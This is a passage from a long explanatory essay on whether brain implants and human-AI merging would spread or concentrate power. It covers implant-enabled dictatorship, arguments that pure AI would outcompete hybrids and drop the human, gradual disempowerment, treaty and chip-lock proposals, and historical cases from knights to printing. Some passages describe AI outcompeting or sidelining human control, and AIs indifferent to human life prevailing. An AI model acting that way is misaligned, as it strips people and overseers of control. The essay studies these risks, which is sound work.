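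Owning a company would let someone rule its customers only if the owner kept control of the devices after selling them, the wearers couldn't leave, and governments allowed it. In principle, governments can prevent this by requiring implants to work with any AI, forbidding remote changes that the wearer hasn't approved, and stopping one person from owning both an implant company and an AI company. Competition might also help. Musk and Altman are rivals, so each has a reason to offer better terms than the other, and open designs of the kind Buterin wants would give wearers more choices.

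Competition protects people much better before the operation than after it, though, and power would still be concentrated if three owners ran the world. The reply therefore depends mainly on governments being stronger than the owners, which Current Affairs doubts. It says that Musk spent more than $250 million on Trump's election campaign, and that Trump, in his first week back in office, fired the inspector general overseeing an Agriculture Department inquiry into Neuralink's treatment of animals. Trump fired sixteen other inspectors general at the same time, so the firing is weak evidence of a favour. But it suggests that regulators can lose their independence quickly, even while implants are still a small medical business. Governments would probably find it easier to pass strict rules now than after the owners have billions of customers.

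### Lasting dictatorship

Fukuyama told Walker that past dictators used labour camps and propaganda to try to make people compliant, but failed because it was in people's nature to resist. He wondered whether future rulers would have better tools. Rafferty (2020) argues in *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that brain-computer interfaces would be such a tool. An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ended.

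Jack Rafferty argues that brain implants could protect dictatorships from the revolts and coups that bring them down. Cameras and informers can show a ruler what people do, but a careful official who has lost faith in the regime can hide it until he sees a chance to act, and revolts and coups depend on people like him. A device that read attitudes would expose him before he had spoken to anyone. A device that could also stimulate the brain might punish disloyal thoughts as they formed, or make him loyal. Captured rebels, once implanted and altered, would lead the police to their friends. The ruler would no longer need to appease anybody, and would avoid the public anger that crackdowns often cause.

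Altering thoughts would be even more dangerous than reading them, because people might have little defence against it. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav, 2021) makes this point about hostile AI, and it applies equally to states. Humans have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain didn't evolve to resist signals sent straight to its neurons.

Rafferty (2021), a journal version of the argument, describes how such regimes could spread without conquest. Nuclear weapons would protect them from invasion, and the devices would protect them from revolt. Democracies would still collapse occasionally, as they do today, but they would never recover.

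Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose that in any decade a democracy has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has the same chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, about half of all countries would be democracies. If the devices made dictatorships permanent, only 60 per cent of the original democracies would be left after a century and 21 per cent after three centuries. Even if the devices only cut a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy to half a per cent per decade, about one country in eleven would be a democracy in the long run.

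In the 2020 post, Rafferty also estimated the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying five guesses:

- 70 per cent that sufficiently advanced interfaces are developed and become popular
- 30 per cent that some government then uses them to control its population
- 5 per cent that this kind of rule spreads across the world
- 90 per cent that it reaches practically everyone
- 90 per cent that it lasts indefinitely

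The product is about 0.85 per cent, which Rafferty rounds to 1. That is nearly ten times the 0.1 per cent that the philosopher Toby Ord gives for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the same period. Rafferty calls his guesses conservative, but he is only moderately confident that the answer is right to within a factor of ten.

Carl Shulman, who had looked into the subject with colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the 70 per cent was too high. He expected human-level AI to come before comprehensive mind-reading, partly because it is so difficult to experiment on living brains. Signals in the optic nerve correspond to what the eye sees in much the same way in everyone, but each person develops their own way of representing a complex thought, such as contempt for the government, so a decoder trained on some people may not work on others. But Shulman thought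 the 5 per cent was too low, because a state that got ahead in AI or space colonization might outgrow the rest of the world.

Another reader of the post doubted that the punishment would work, since people might learn to think forbidden thoughts in ways the device didn't recognise. The device's mistakes would also cause trouble for the regime. Suppose that 1 per cent of a country's 10 million people are disloyal and that the device judges 95 per cent of people correctly. It would flag 95,000 disloyal people and 495,000 loyal ones, so about five in six of those flagged would be innocent. A government that arrested them all would make many enemies. But it could still use the device to decide whom to watch more closely, and fear of being flagged might keep many others quiet.

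Rulers also have to decide whether to implant their own generals and ministers. If they don't, a coup is still possible, and one reply to the post held that revolts rarely succeed unless part of the elite changes sides. Rafferty had already considered this, arguing that the plotters would have to seize the system and then choose to free everyone it controlled. They could keep it for themselves instead, so a coup could easily leave the dictatorship in place under a new ruler.

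The argument depends on a device that can read or change political attitudes, a population in which most people wear it, and a state that controls it. Rafferty (2021) suggests ways to counter each of these. Countries could ban non-medical implants by treaty, as many have banned land mines, although governments tend to drop such commitments in a crisis. Designers could favour devices that only read signals and need no surgery. Rebels could disable implants by hacking them or with an electromagnetic pulse, though this looks risky for anyone who needs an implant to move or speak.

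Shulman's best reply is that free societies could use the same technology to protect themselves. Soldiers and police could swear to uphold the constitution while an openly inspected device checked that they meant it. National leaders could prove to one another that they had no secret weapons programmes, which would make treaties much easier to enforce. In the invented example, if democracies also cut their chance of collapse to half a per cent per decade, 86 per cent of them would survive for three centuries.

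Whether integration concentrates power depends on who can inspect whom. A device that checks sincerity would help keep power distributed if the public could use it on its generals, but would concentrate power if only the generals could use it on the public. Countries with working courts and elections could insist that the public be able to check the generals, provided they did so before anyone could overrule them, but a dictator would have no reason to agree.

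## The case that AI would outrun even integrated humans

Critics who fear an enhanced elite, or a dictator with access to everyone's implants, still expect humans to be in charge. Others expect AI to take over no matter how closely people integrate with it. They think the human in a human-machine pair would become a burden, so such pairs would lose to machines working alone. If they are right, distributing implants fairly would make little difference to who holds power.

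### A mechanical horse and a bird in an aircraft

On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answer "No" to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare an augmented human with a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T went on sale. They concede that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car. But they argue that nobody would have built one before the racing car, or at about the same time, even with a twenty-year head start on the first mass-market car. The horse's builders would have had to fit everything to a living animal, while car makers could use whatever engine worked.

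Given that concession, the argument depends on AI arriving before integrated humans, and a long enough delay to AI would reverse the order. Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on timing. If a person could download experiences and control ten computers with her mind, they argue, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. Musk would presumably reply that a person joined to an AI would control the million computers too, through her AI half. That would help less the more often the AI half had to wait for her.

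They also doubt that an interface would add much. The visual cortex is already good at absorbing information from the internet through a screen. To beat reading, an interface would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing thoughts, skills and unstated beliefs, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain encodes these. Keyboards and steering wheels are also hard to beat for output. Musk's complaint was mainly about output, and researchers can measure whether people type faster with implants than with their thumbs. The point about input seems stronger, because a faster connection doesn't help someone who can't understand any faster.

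If scientists began to decode the brain's formats, Yudkowsky and Soares wonder whether AI researchers would use the unfinished work before biologists could complete it. This is speculative, but an AI developer can test an idea on a computer within days, while a device maker needs surgery, volunteers and a regulator's permission. Research meant to help people keep up with AI might therefore widen the gap.

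Wiblin made a similar case to Buterin in their 80,000 Hours interview. He asked which would fly faster from New York to London, a pure machine or one built around a bird that still did some of the work. The bird would only slow the aircraft down. Wiblin expected the brain, a "static, legacy piece of technology" that wasn't designed for the purpose, to slow an AI down in the same way. He also thought dangerous AI might well arrive within five or ten years, before the interfaces were ready.

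Buterin replied that flight is unusually easy to specify. Engineers can treat it as a mathematics problem and ignore society, whereas nobody can define so neatly what intelligence is supposed to achieve. This gives people a role in setting goals, but they don't have to take part in every step, just as a passenger can choose a destination without helping to fly the aircraft. Many of the contests that decide who has power also have a clear measure of success, such as a trading firm's profits or the ground an army holds.

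He also argued that success often depends on political games. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved largely to play such games through deception, counter-deception and signalling. People are therefore already well adapted to complicated social settings. This advantage should last longest where the other parties are human and prefer to deal with a human. A senator may trust a colleague of twenty years more than any machine. But the colleague could be repeating what an AI told him to say, and the advantage shrinks as AIs negotiate more with one another. Buterin's plans for defence allow for the possibility of superhumanly persuasive AI, so he doesn't seem to expect people to keep a monopoly on social skill.

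His third reply is that developers are already building the aircraft around a bird, because they train AI on "terabytes of text and video created by birds". He thinks some of what is human in that material is essential. That may be true, but it shows only that developers needed people's writing to build AI, not that a finished AI needs a person attached to it. Aircraft designers could learn a great deal from birds without putting one in the aircraft. If AI kept needing new human material, people could sell it, but they wouldn't necessarily make the decisions.

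Buterin himself doubted how long these replies would hold. He said that even if the human part is useful in the short term, competition might later remove it, and perhaps consciousness with it. He fears the same could happen in the economy of uploads that Hanson imagines.

### Why competition might remove the human part

Wiblin's main worry was that the pressures that make people adopt AI would also make them drop the human. The argument goes roughly as follows:

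1. The AI half of a pair improves quickly and the human half hardly improves at all.
2. At some point the human half costs the pair more in delay than it adds in judgement.
3. Whoever then lets the AI act alone gains an advantage in business or war.
4. Rivals have to do the same or lose.
5. So pairs survive only where something restrains AI that acts alone.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a person could slow an AI down. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes a powerful AI that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, and an AI can do it 100 times faster. The AI alone finishes in an hour. If the person has to do 5 per cent of the job herself, the pair takes about six hours. Now suppose the AI becomes 10,000 times faster than she is. Alone it needs 36 seconds,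 but the pair still needs just over five hours. However fast the AI gets, the pair can never be more than 20 times as fast as she was by herself. A better interface would save her time giving instructions but not making decisions. To raise the limit, she would have to think faster or leave more of the decisions to the AI.

The human part of an integrated system might disappear even if no one deliberately removes it. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), a post on Kaj Sotala's website, describes a scenario of Nick Bostrom's in which people learn to hand over all their thinking to external programs that are not conscious. Someone whose implant requests her approval fifty times a second is, in practice, not making the decisions. The post also describes Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral genetic material that a biologist copied repeatedly in a test tube. Because the strands no longer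 had to infect anything, the shorter ones copied faster and took over, and most of the original sequence was lost. The post suggests that AIs with no duty to respect human life and property might likewise outcompete those that try to protect people.

The second step of the argument seems the least certain. A person who catches one ruinous mistake a year may be worth a lot of delay, especially if her AI's goals differ from hers in ways that only she would notice. The first step also applies poorly to uploads, because a faster computer could speed up an upload's thinking. But uploads are the furthest off of any form of integration, so they do little to answer the objection that integration would come too late.

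The fourth step holds only where losing is unacceptable. A restaurant can keep a slow human chef for decades if its customers like her cooking. An air force that needs six hours to plan what its enemy plans in one may not be able to keep its human planners. The argument is therefore strongest in war, finance and computer security, where speed often decides the result, and control over those fields would bring much control over others. It resembles the worry about gradual disempowerment, that people lose influence as institutions stop needing them.

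Buterin uses competition as an argument for merging humans with AI. He told Wiblin that in any world with some competition left, the side willing to hand all its decisions to the bots will win. But the superintelligent humans he hopes for would face the same competition if they insisted on making their own decisions, unless their human part had become as quick and useful as whatever might replace it.

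### Who would restrain pure AI

Wiblin thought the outcome depended on whether anyone could ban pure AI and insist on hybrids at all times, which he called "a heavy lift". This is a problem for Buterin, whose case for merging assumes that there is no world government able to prevent superintelligence. Without such a government, nobody can stop people from building pure AI that outcompetes the hybrids. If one did exist, it could hold back superintelligence directly, and people would not need to merge to survive it.

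A rule that permits hybrids and forbids pure AI would also be harder to enforce than a limit on all advanced AI. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but she can't easily tell whether the person connected to them is deciding anything. Buterin said in the same interview that people want bright lines so they can be sure nobody will use a safety rule for other purposes. Nuclear weapons happened to offer such lines, but he did not know what the AI equivalent would be.

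Buterin has strong reasons to fear the authority that would do the enforcing. He told Wiblin that putting all the power into one organisation would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". In his January 2025 essay, he adds that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites Covid, where research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also expects any government that regulates AI to exempt its own military, although he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

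Many people may share his fear. In 2023 he ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group. The majority chose delay every time, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not representative of the public, but the results suggest that people might accept a ban on everyone more readily than a rule allowing only a few groups to build such AI.

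Buterin prefers milder restraints. One is to make users legally liable for the harm their AI does, which would encourage developers to build systems that respond to their users, or "mecha suits for the human mind". Liability would make it costly to remove the human without requiring a central body to approve each system. But he grants that it doesn't reach militaries and others above the law, and militaries are among those with the most to gain from speed.

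If Buterin became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so any one of the three bodies could stop everybody, but even all three together couldn't shut down one country's machines while keeping another's running. This would make the central power hard to abuse, but somebody would still have to stop factories from making chips without the lock. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, because in five years a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer does now. A year or two would also be too short for brain interfaces, if Naam was right that they might need fifty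 years.

Declining to restrain anyone by treaty may also lead to a central authority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the leading project to build human-level AI could become a de facto world government if its capabilities grew fast enough. It considers a private company the least likely to do this, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power and can monitor the company.

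### Halting the race

Yudkowsky and Soares want a long, worldwide ban on developing advanced AI to prevent extinction, and would want it even if nobody had proposed merging with machines. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they respond to fears of a Big Brother state by arguing that governments already ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The ban would apply to governments as well as companies. They argue that it need not intrude on ordinary life any more than nuclear controls do, if it starts soon, while frontier AI still requires huge numbers of specialised chips.

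*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and begin as the only members of its executive council. The treaty would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Anyone with more than 16 top-end, H100-class chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

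If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Such a rule would affect many university laboratories but not households. Because better algorithms need less computing to produce the same ability, the treaty also bans some research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Policing what scientists study is more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their plan doesn't yet exist and that the plan creates some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course creates more.

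Others object to the means needed to limit AI. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that limits would need "an unprecedented degree of government surveillance and coercion". It predicts that people will take the risk instead, and expresses hope that faster integration with machines will help them keep control of the world. This approach needs no treaty, but it doesn't answer the argument that AI would outcompete even integrated humans. Supporters of merging may need a halt to AI development more than anyone, since integrated humans could catch up only if someone held AI back.

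### Smarter people instead of faster ones

Yudkowsky and Soares do favour making humans smarter, but for a different purpose. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that it could help solve the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that reliably pursues what people want. It compares present-day researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a theory that felt convincing from one that worked. People a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to succeed. Unlike an AI, they would also start out with human motives. They would not need to think as fast as a machine, and most of the methods under discussion are biological, such as selecting or editing genes.

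Some supporters are more ambitious. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so probably nobody alive has.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that smarter people would make human extinction less likely. Its reasoning is that making everyone less smart would not reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best one, so raising it would probably help. The first premise is doubtful for AI risk, because a less intelligent humanity might never have been able to build a superintelligence. Smarter people could also build a dangerous one sooner, which is a good reason to have the halt first, as Yudkowsky and Soares insist.

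The other reason is that human enhancement would take a long time. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many enhanced researchers would then need years or decades more to solve the problem. A halt might therefore have to last forty years, through about ten American presidential elections. Methods that work on adults would take less time, but they are more speculative.

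The plan would spread power less evenly than Musk's billions of symbiotes would. A small group of exceptionally able people would work on the most consequential machine anyone has built, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and place them in a well-designed institution. The group would at least depend on others for money, laboratories and permission, so it would be easier to stop than a superintelligence. But that check would last only until the researchers succeeded, and somebody would have to decide beforehand whose wishes the machine should follow.

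## Whether power follows the people who are needed: the historical record

Yudkowsky and Soares's enhanced researchers would still need other people's support, much as rulers have for most of history. Rulers needed farmers, clerks, taxpayers and soldiers, who could sometimes demand something in return. Some writers think this explains most of the power that ordinary people have ever had. Their argument leads to a fourth view of human-machine integration, which is that making people more capable protects their power only if it keeps them needed.

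Musk expects billions of human-AI symbiotes to be safe because each would be strong. According to the participation argument, strength isn't enough. Ten million brilliant people would have as little to withhold as Harari's "useless class" if no employer, tax office or army needed them. They could still revolt, but a ruler would lose little by crushing them.

### Why being needed might give people power

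*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) broadens Harari's argument that states look after the people they need. Governments also rely on citizens for taxes, and a government that wants motivated soldiers has a reason to offer them rights as well as schools. Even dictators need people, at least to staff the secret police, and police officers can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may give citizens more influence over the state than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

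Their closest real example is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and taxes its people lightly or not at all. It can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and has less reason to listen to anyone else. AI might put every government in that position. Taxes would come from the profits of AI systems, machines would do much of the policing, and people would lose influence even though no AI had tried to take it.

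In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel raised a similar worry, based on the long history of democracy. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. One popular explanation is industrialisation. A factory can't usefully be divided among the poor as farmland can, so factory owners have less to fear than landowners from letting poor people vote. They also profit from educated workers, and have more to fear from city crowds and conscripts with rifles. Automation would undo most of this. Owners would no longer need workers, machines could suppress protests, and a large class living on welfare would have good reason to vote for taking the owners' wealth. Garfinkel estimated a roughly four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller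 share of people will live in democracies than do now. That figure seems too confident, since nobody has counted how often two-century trends reverse.

The political scientist David Stasavage's work complicates the claim that dictatorship was normal. In the Democracy Paradox interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he said that early forms of democracy emerged independently in a wide variety of societies, giving the Huron of North America as his example. *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2022), an online summary of his book of that name, explains this pattern by rulers' access to information. Rulers without good officials had to bargain with local people, who knew what there was to tax, while rulers with good officials could tax at will. Dictatorship was therefore less universal than Garfinkel suggests, but the exceptions fit the participation argument rather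 well.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the military part of the argument its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought military organisation shapes a society mainly by determining who has "the ability to use violence". His military participation ratio is the number of people a state uses for military purposes divided by its total population. Andreski expected a higher ratio to go with less inequality, other things being equal. But inequality also depends on how easily armed people can suppress unarmed ones, and he feared that better transport and communications would make it fairly easy to keep down the population of the whole world.

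George Orwell proposed a different rule in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, though he allowed that there would be exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. A simple weapon, he wrote, "gives claws to the weak" as long as nobody can counter it.

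Orwell's rule is based on what a weapon costs, and Andreski's on how many people it takes to use it. The two usually give the same result, because costly weapons tend to have few users. They can give different results for an expensive system that needs millions of people to run it, and at least one such system has existed.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson deny that technology settles such matters by itself. Powerful people choose which technologies to develop and how to use them, they argue, and usually choose what suits themselves unless others are organised enough to make them choose differently. Britain's early factories made their owners rich while wages hardly rose for decades. Workers began to share the gains after they had formed unions and won the vote, and after employers had adopted technologies that created new tasks for them. On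 this account, whether people stay needed is partly a political result, because governments and firms can favour machines that help workers over machines that replace them. (Acemoglu, with James Robinson, also developed the account of industrialisation that Garfinkel uses. The positions are less far apart than they look.)

One of Acemoglu and Johnson's examples is a serious problem for a simple version of the participation argument, because the workers in it were essential to the economy but had almost no power. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 made it much cheaper to clean the kind of cotton that grew inland in the American South. Plantation owners then needed far more field workers, and they got them by expanding slavery. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

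The fourteenth-century plague shows the same thing on a larger scale. It killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, so labourers became scarce nearly everywhere. In England their wages rose and serfdom faded over the next century and a half, but in much of eastern Europe landlords eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. A lord who badly needs workers has a reason to pay them, but also a reason to force them to stay. The participation argument therefore has to be that people gain power when others need them and they are able to refuse.

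### Mounted knights

A knight was an early and expensive union of a person with equipment. The historian Lynn White argued in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that the stirrup made knights possible and led to feudalism. A rider without stirrups who struck with a lance at full gallop risked falling backwards off his horse. With stirrups, he could hold the lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it. According to White, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel understood this in the early eighth century. He seized Church land and gave it to followers who agreed to serve him on horseback.

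White estimated that one horseman's equipment cost about as much as twenty oxen, the plough teams of at least ten peasant families. Under Charlemagne, Charles Martel's grandson, poorer freemen could pool their resources to equip one of them. Fighting thus became an occupation for landholders, and the peasants who supported them lost much of their standing. Orwell and Andreski would both expect this.

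White's critics dispute the first step. Historians including Peter Sawyer, Rodney Hilton and Bernard Bachrach found the evidence for a cavalry revolution under Charles Martel very weak. Few eighth-century warriors' graves contain stirrups. The Bayeux Tapestry, from the later eleventh century, still shows many Norman horsemen throwing their lances or stabbing overarm. The Byzantines and the Chinese also had stirrups but didn't develop anything much like Frankish feudalism. White himself accepted that a new device only makes something possible, without forcing anyone to do it.

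A different account dates the decisive change to around the year 1000, some 250 years after Charles Martel. As royal authority weakened, local lords built castles and took over the king's rights to tax, judge and summon men to fight. In this account, institutions mattered more than stirrups, because lords could hardly have taken over the courts if the king had been strong enough to stop them. Historians dispute this account too, and some think the change was slower and began earlier.

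The critics seem right that the stirrup didn't create the feudal order, but the price of a horse and armour helps explain why so few people dominated it. It also matters that knights and lords came to control their own horses and land. A king who couldn't pay an army in cash had to pay in estates, and those estates gave his vassals the means to defy him. Power became more dispersed between kings and lords, but peasants had less of it.

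The decline of the knights supports the participation argument better than their rise does. At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen on foot, many of them craftsmen with pikes and heavy clubs, destroyed an army of French knights. Within a few years, craft guilds had won a share in governing several Flemish cities. The townsmen had cheap weapons and large numbers and, just as important, they already had guilds that could demand something in return for their service.

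### Mass armies and railways

For centuries, food limited the size of armies. Armies had to haul their supplies in wagons or live off the land they crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways removed this limit. France made the first major military use of trains in its Italian campaign of 1859. By 1914 trains could move and feed millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them.

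The researchers compiled figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They divided the size of each army by the country's population, which comes very close to Andreski's ratio. The longer working-paper version by Onorato and colleagues gives these averages for years in which a great power was at war:

| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
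| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew fivefold between the seventeenth century and the nineteenth, but populations grew too, so the share of people who served hardly changed. That share doubled in the twentieth century, mostly because of the two world wars. Comparing each country with itself over time, Onorato and colleagues found that wartime forces were about 2 million larger after 1859 and the share serving about two percentage points higher. The share fell by about the same amount after 1970, around when cruise missiles became practical, because armies that could hit distant targets accurately had less need for large numbers of soldiers.

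Many historians instead attribute the mass army to the French Revolution and its idea of the nation in arms. In 1793 the revolutionary government declared the *levée en masse*, which made anyone liable to serve. Onorato and colleagues, however, found no general rise in army size or participation after 1789. The *levée* was a brief emergency measure, and Napoleon went back to a system in which rich men could pay substitutes. HistoryNet accepts that the *levée* was incomplete and temporary, but argues that the idea of organised public service, and the bureaucracies that grew up afterwards, prepared the way for mass armies.

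These accounts fit together fairly well. The working paper uses literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, on the theory that schools teach people to feel French or German. Higher literacy was associated with larger armies mainly in countries that already had many railways, which suggests that patriotism increased the size of armies once there were railways to carry the soldiers.

The evidence is against the idea that states generally built railways because they wanted large armies, since governments that expected a war tended to nationalise their railways without laying more track. The finding on missiles is weaker because great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons and satellites arrived in the same period.

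There is some evidence that soldiers gained power as armies grew. Very large armies needed the middle classes as well as the poor, and most of the great powers made conscription universal between 1868 and 1917. Several countries gave all men the vote around the time of the First World War. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, almost tripling the electorate. Taxes on the rich rose steeply, and the share of income going to the richest fell in the countries that fought. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age to 18, after years of complaints that men too young to vote were dying in Vietnam.

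Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favour the state over the individual fits this period poorly. Railways, artillery and battleships were very expensive, and he thought every military development since the breech-loading rifle had had this effect. Yet voters in several of the countries with the most expensive armies gained power during that period. The number of people those armies needed explains this better than the cost of their equipment.

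But the number of people a state mobilises doesn't fully explain whether they gain power. Russia adopted universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. The working paper found that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than other states did, but that could be because people with rights are more willing to fight, rather than because fighting earns them rights. The historian Walter Scheidel, who credits the world wars with greatly reducing inequality, finds that the Napoleonic wars and the American Civil War had mixed effects.

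Communist dictatorships are the clearest counterexample. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared the number of soldiers per thousand people in similar countries. North Korea had 38.0 and South Korea 14.7, while East Germany had 14.0 and West Germany 7.8. An estimated 4 to 5 per cent of North Koreans are in uniform, still one of the highest ratios in the world, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Can You Guess the Countries with the Highest Share of Residents* (2026). South Korea, with a much lower ratio, became a democracy in 1987.

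The political sociologist Yagil Levy has a good explanation for such differences. He argues that military service brings rights only when a group can convert its importance in the army into rewards in civilian life, and that the participation ratio is only one of several things that affect whether it can. The British army needed its conscripts in 1918 and the North Korean army needs its conscripts now, but only the British ones could join a union, read an opposition newspaper and vote against the government, so only they could make the government reward their service.

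The argument can also be tested in reverse, by looking at what happened when rich countries stopped needing mass armies. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and about 0.4 per cent of Americans are now on active duty, but Americans have not lost the vote. This counts against the purely military version of the argument, though a defender of the broader version can reply that the government still needs their work and taxes.

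### Writing

Writing served rulers for thousands of years before most people could use it. The oldest known texts come from Uruk, in southern Mesopotamia, and date from shortly before 3000 BC. About 85 per cent of the earliest tablets are administrative records of goods, animals and workers, and most of the rest are word lists for training scribes. One sign, a human head with a bowl, stands for a ration. Archaeologists have found huge numbers of plain bowls at Uruk, and many suspect that officials used them to hand out grain to forced labourers.

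A ruler with records can know what each village owes without asking its elders. If Stasavage is right that rulers bargained when they lacked such information, writing weakened one of the main reasons for bargaining. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss concluded in *Tristes Tropiques* (1955) that writing's first function was to make it easier to enslave people.

Writing was not the only way to run a large empire. The Incas ruled perhaps 10 million people without writing as we know it, keeping records on knotted cords. In Athens, writing may have helped spread power more widely. In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt suggested that the Greek alphabet, which was much easier to learn than Mesopotamian script, helped make Athenian democracy possible. But William Harris later estimated in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that perhaps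 only 5 to 10 per cent of the people around Athens could read and write.

Athenians could vote to expel a politician for ten years by scratching his name on pieces of broken pottery. Archaeologists found about 190 such pieces in one well, all naming the general Themistocles, and judged from the handwriting that only 14 or so people had written them. These people had evidently prepared votes for others to cast, perhaps as a service to voters who couldn't write or as part of an organised campaign. Either way, Athens gave power to people who depended on others for writing, because its laws counted their votes equally and its fleet needed thousands of poor men as rowers.

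Mass literacy came late. In the data that Onorato and colleagues assembled, more than three quarters of adults could read in Prussia from about 1850, in Britain from 1870 and in France from 1889. In several countries, the right to vote was spreading at around the same time. But Sweden reached the same level of literacy by about 1711 under an absolute monarch, largely because the Church wanted people to read scripture, and the Soviet Union reached it by 1939 under Stalin.

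Lévi-Strauss noticed that compulsory schooling in nineteenth-century Europe spread along with conscription and factory work. This fits the participation argument, since states taught people to read when they needed them as soldiers and workers. It also shows that literacy alone guarantees little. People who can read can study a pamphlet or obey a printed order, and a government that controls the presses can decide which they see. Scribes had the advantage for so long because years of training are expensive, but institutions explain most of what happened afterwards.

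The literacy of scribes is a closer precedent for implants than rifles are, because it changes what a person can do with her own mind. If integration took even a small fraction as long as writing did to reach most people, its first users would have generations to arrange things in their favor. Modern technologies spread much faster than writing did, though their first users may also need less time to entrench themselves.

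### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. A press and a set of type were expensive, but each additional copy was cheap, and the price of books fell by about two thirds over the next fifty years. Printing doesn't fit neatly into either of Orwell's categories, because not everyone could own a press, but a few people with one could reach very many readers.

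The economist Jeremiah Dittmar, in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), compared European cities that had a printing press by 1500 with similar cities that didn't. The two groups had grown at similar rates before printing. Between 1500 and 1600, the populations of cities with presses grew about 21 percentage points more, when average growth was 30%. This is evidence of an economic effect, but it doesn't show who in those cities gained power.

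Jared Rubin, also an economist, comes closer to that question in *Printing and Protestants* (2014). He found that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Richer or more bookish cities might have been more likely both to get a press and to leave the Catholic Church, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press. Early printers trained in Mainz and spread outwards, so distance affected which cities got a press for reasons unrelated to how bookish they were.

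The method works only if being near Mainz affected a city's religion through printing alone, apart from effects Rubin could adjust for. This is hard to be sure of, because many of the nearby cities belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, whose emperor was too weak to suppress heresy in every town and principality. Printing probably did help the Reformation, but the emperor's weakness probably made it easier for printing to have that effect.

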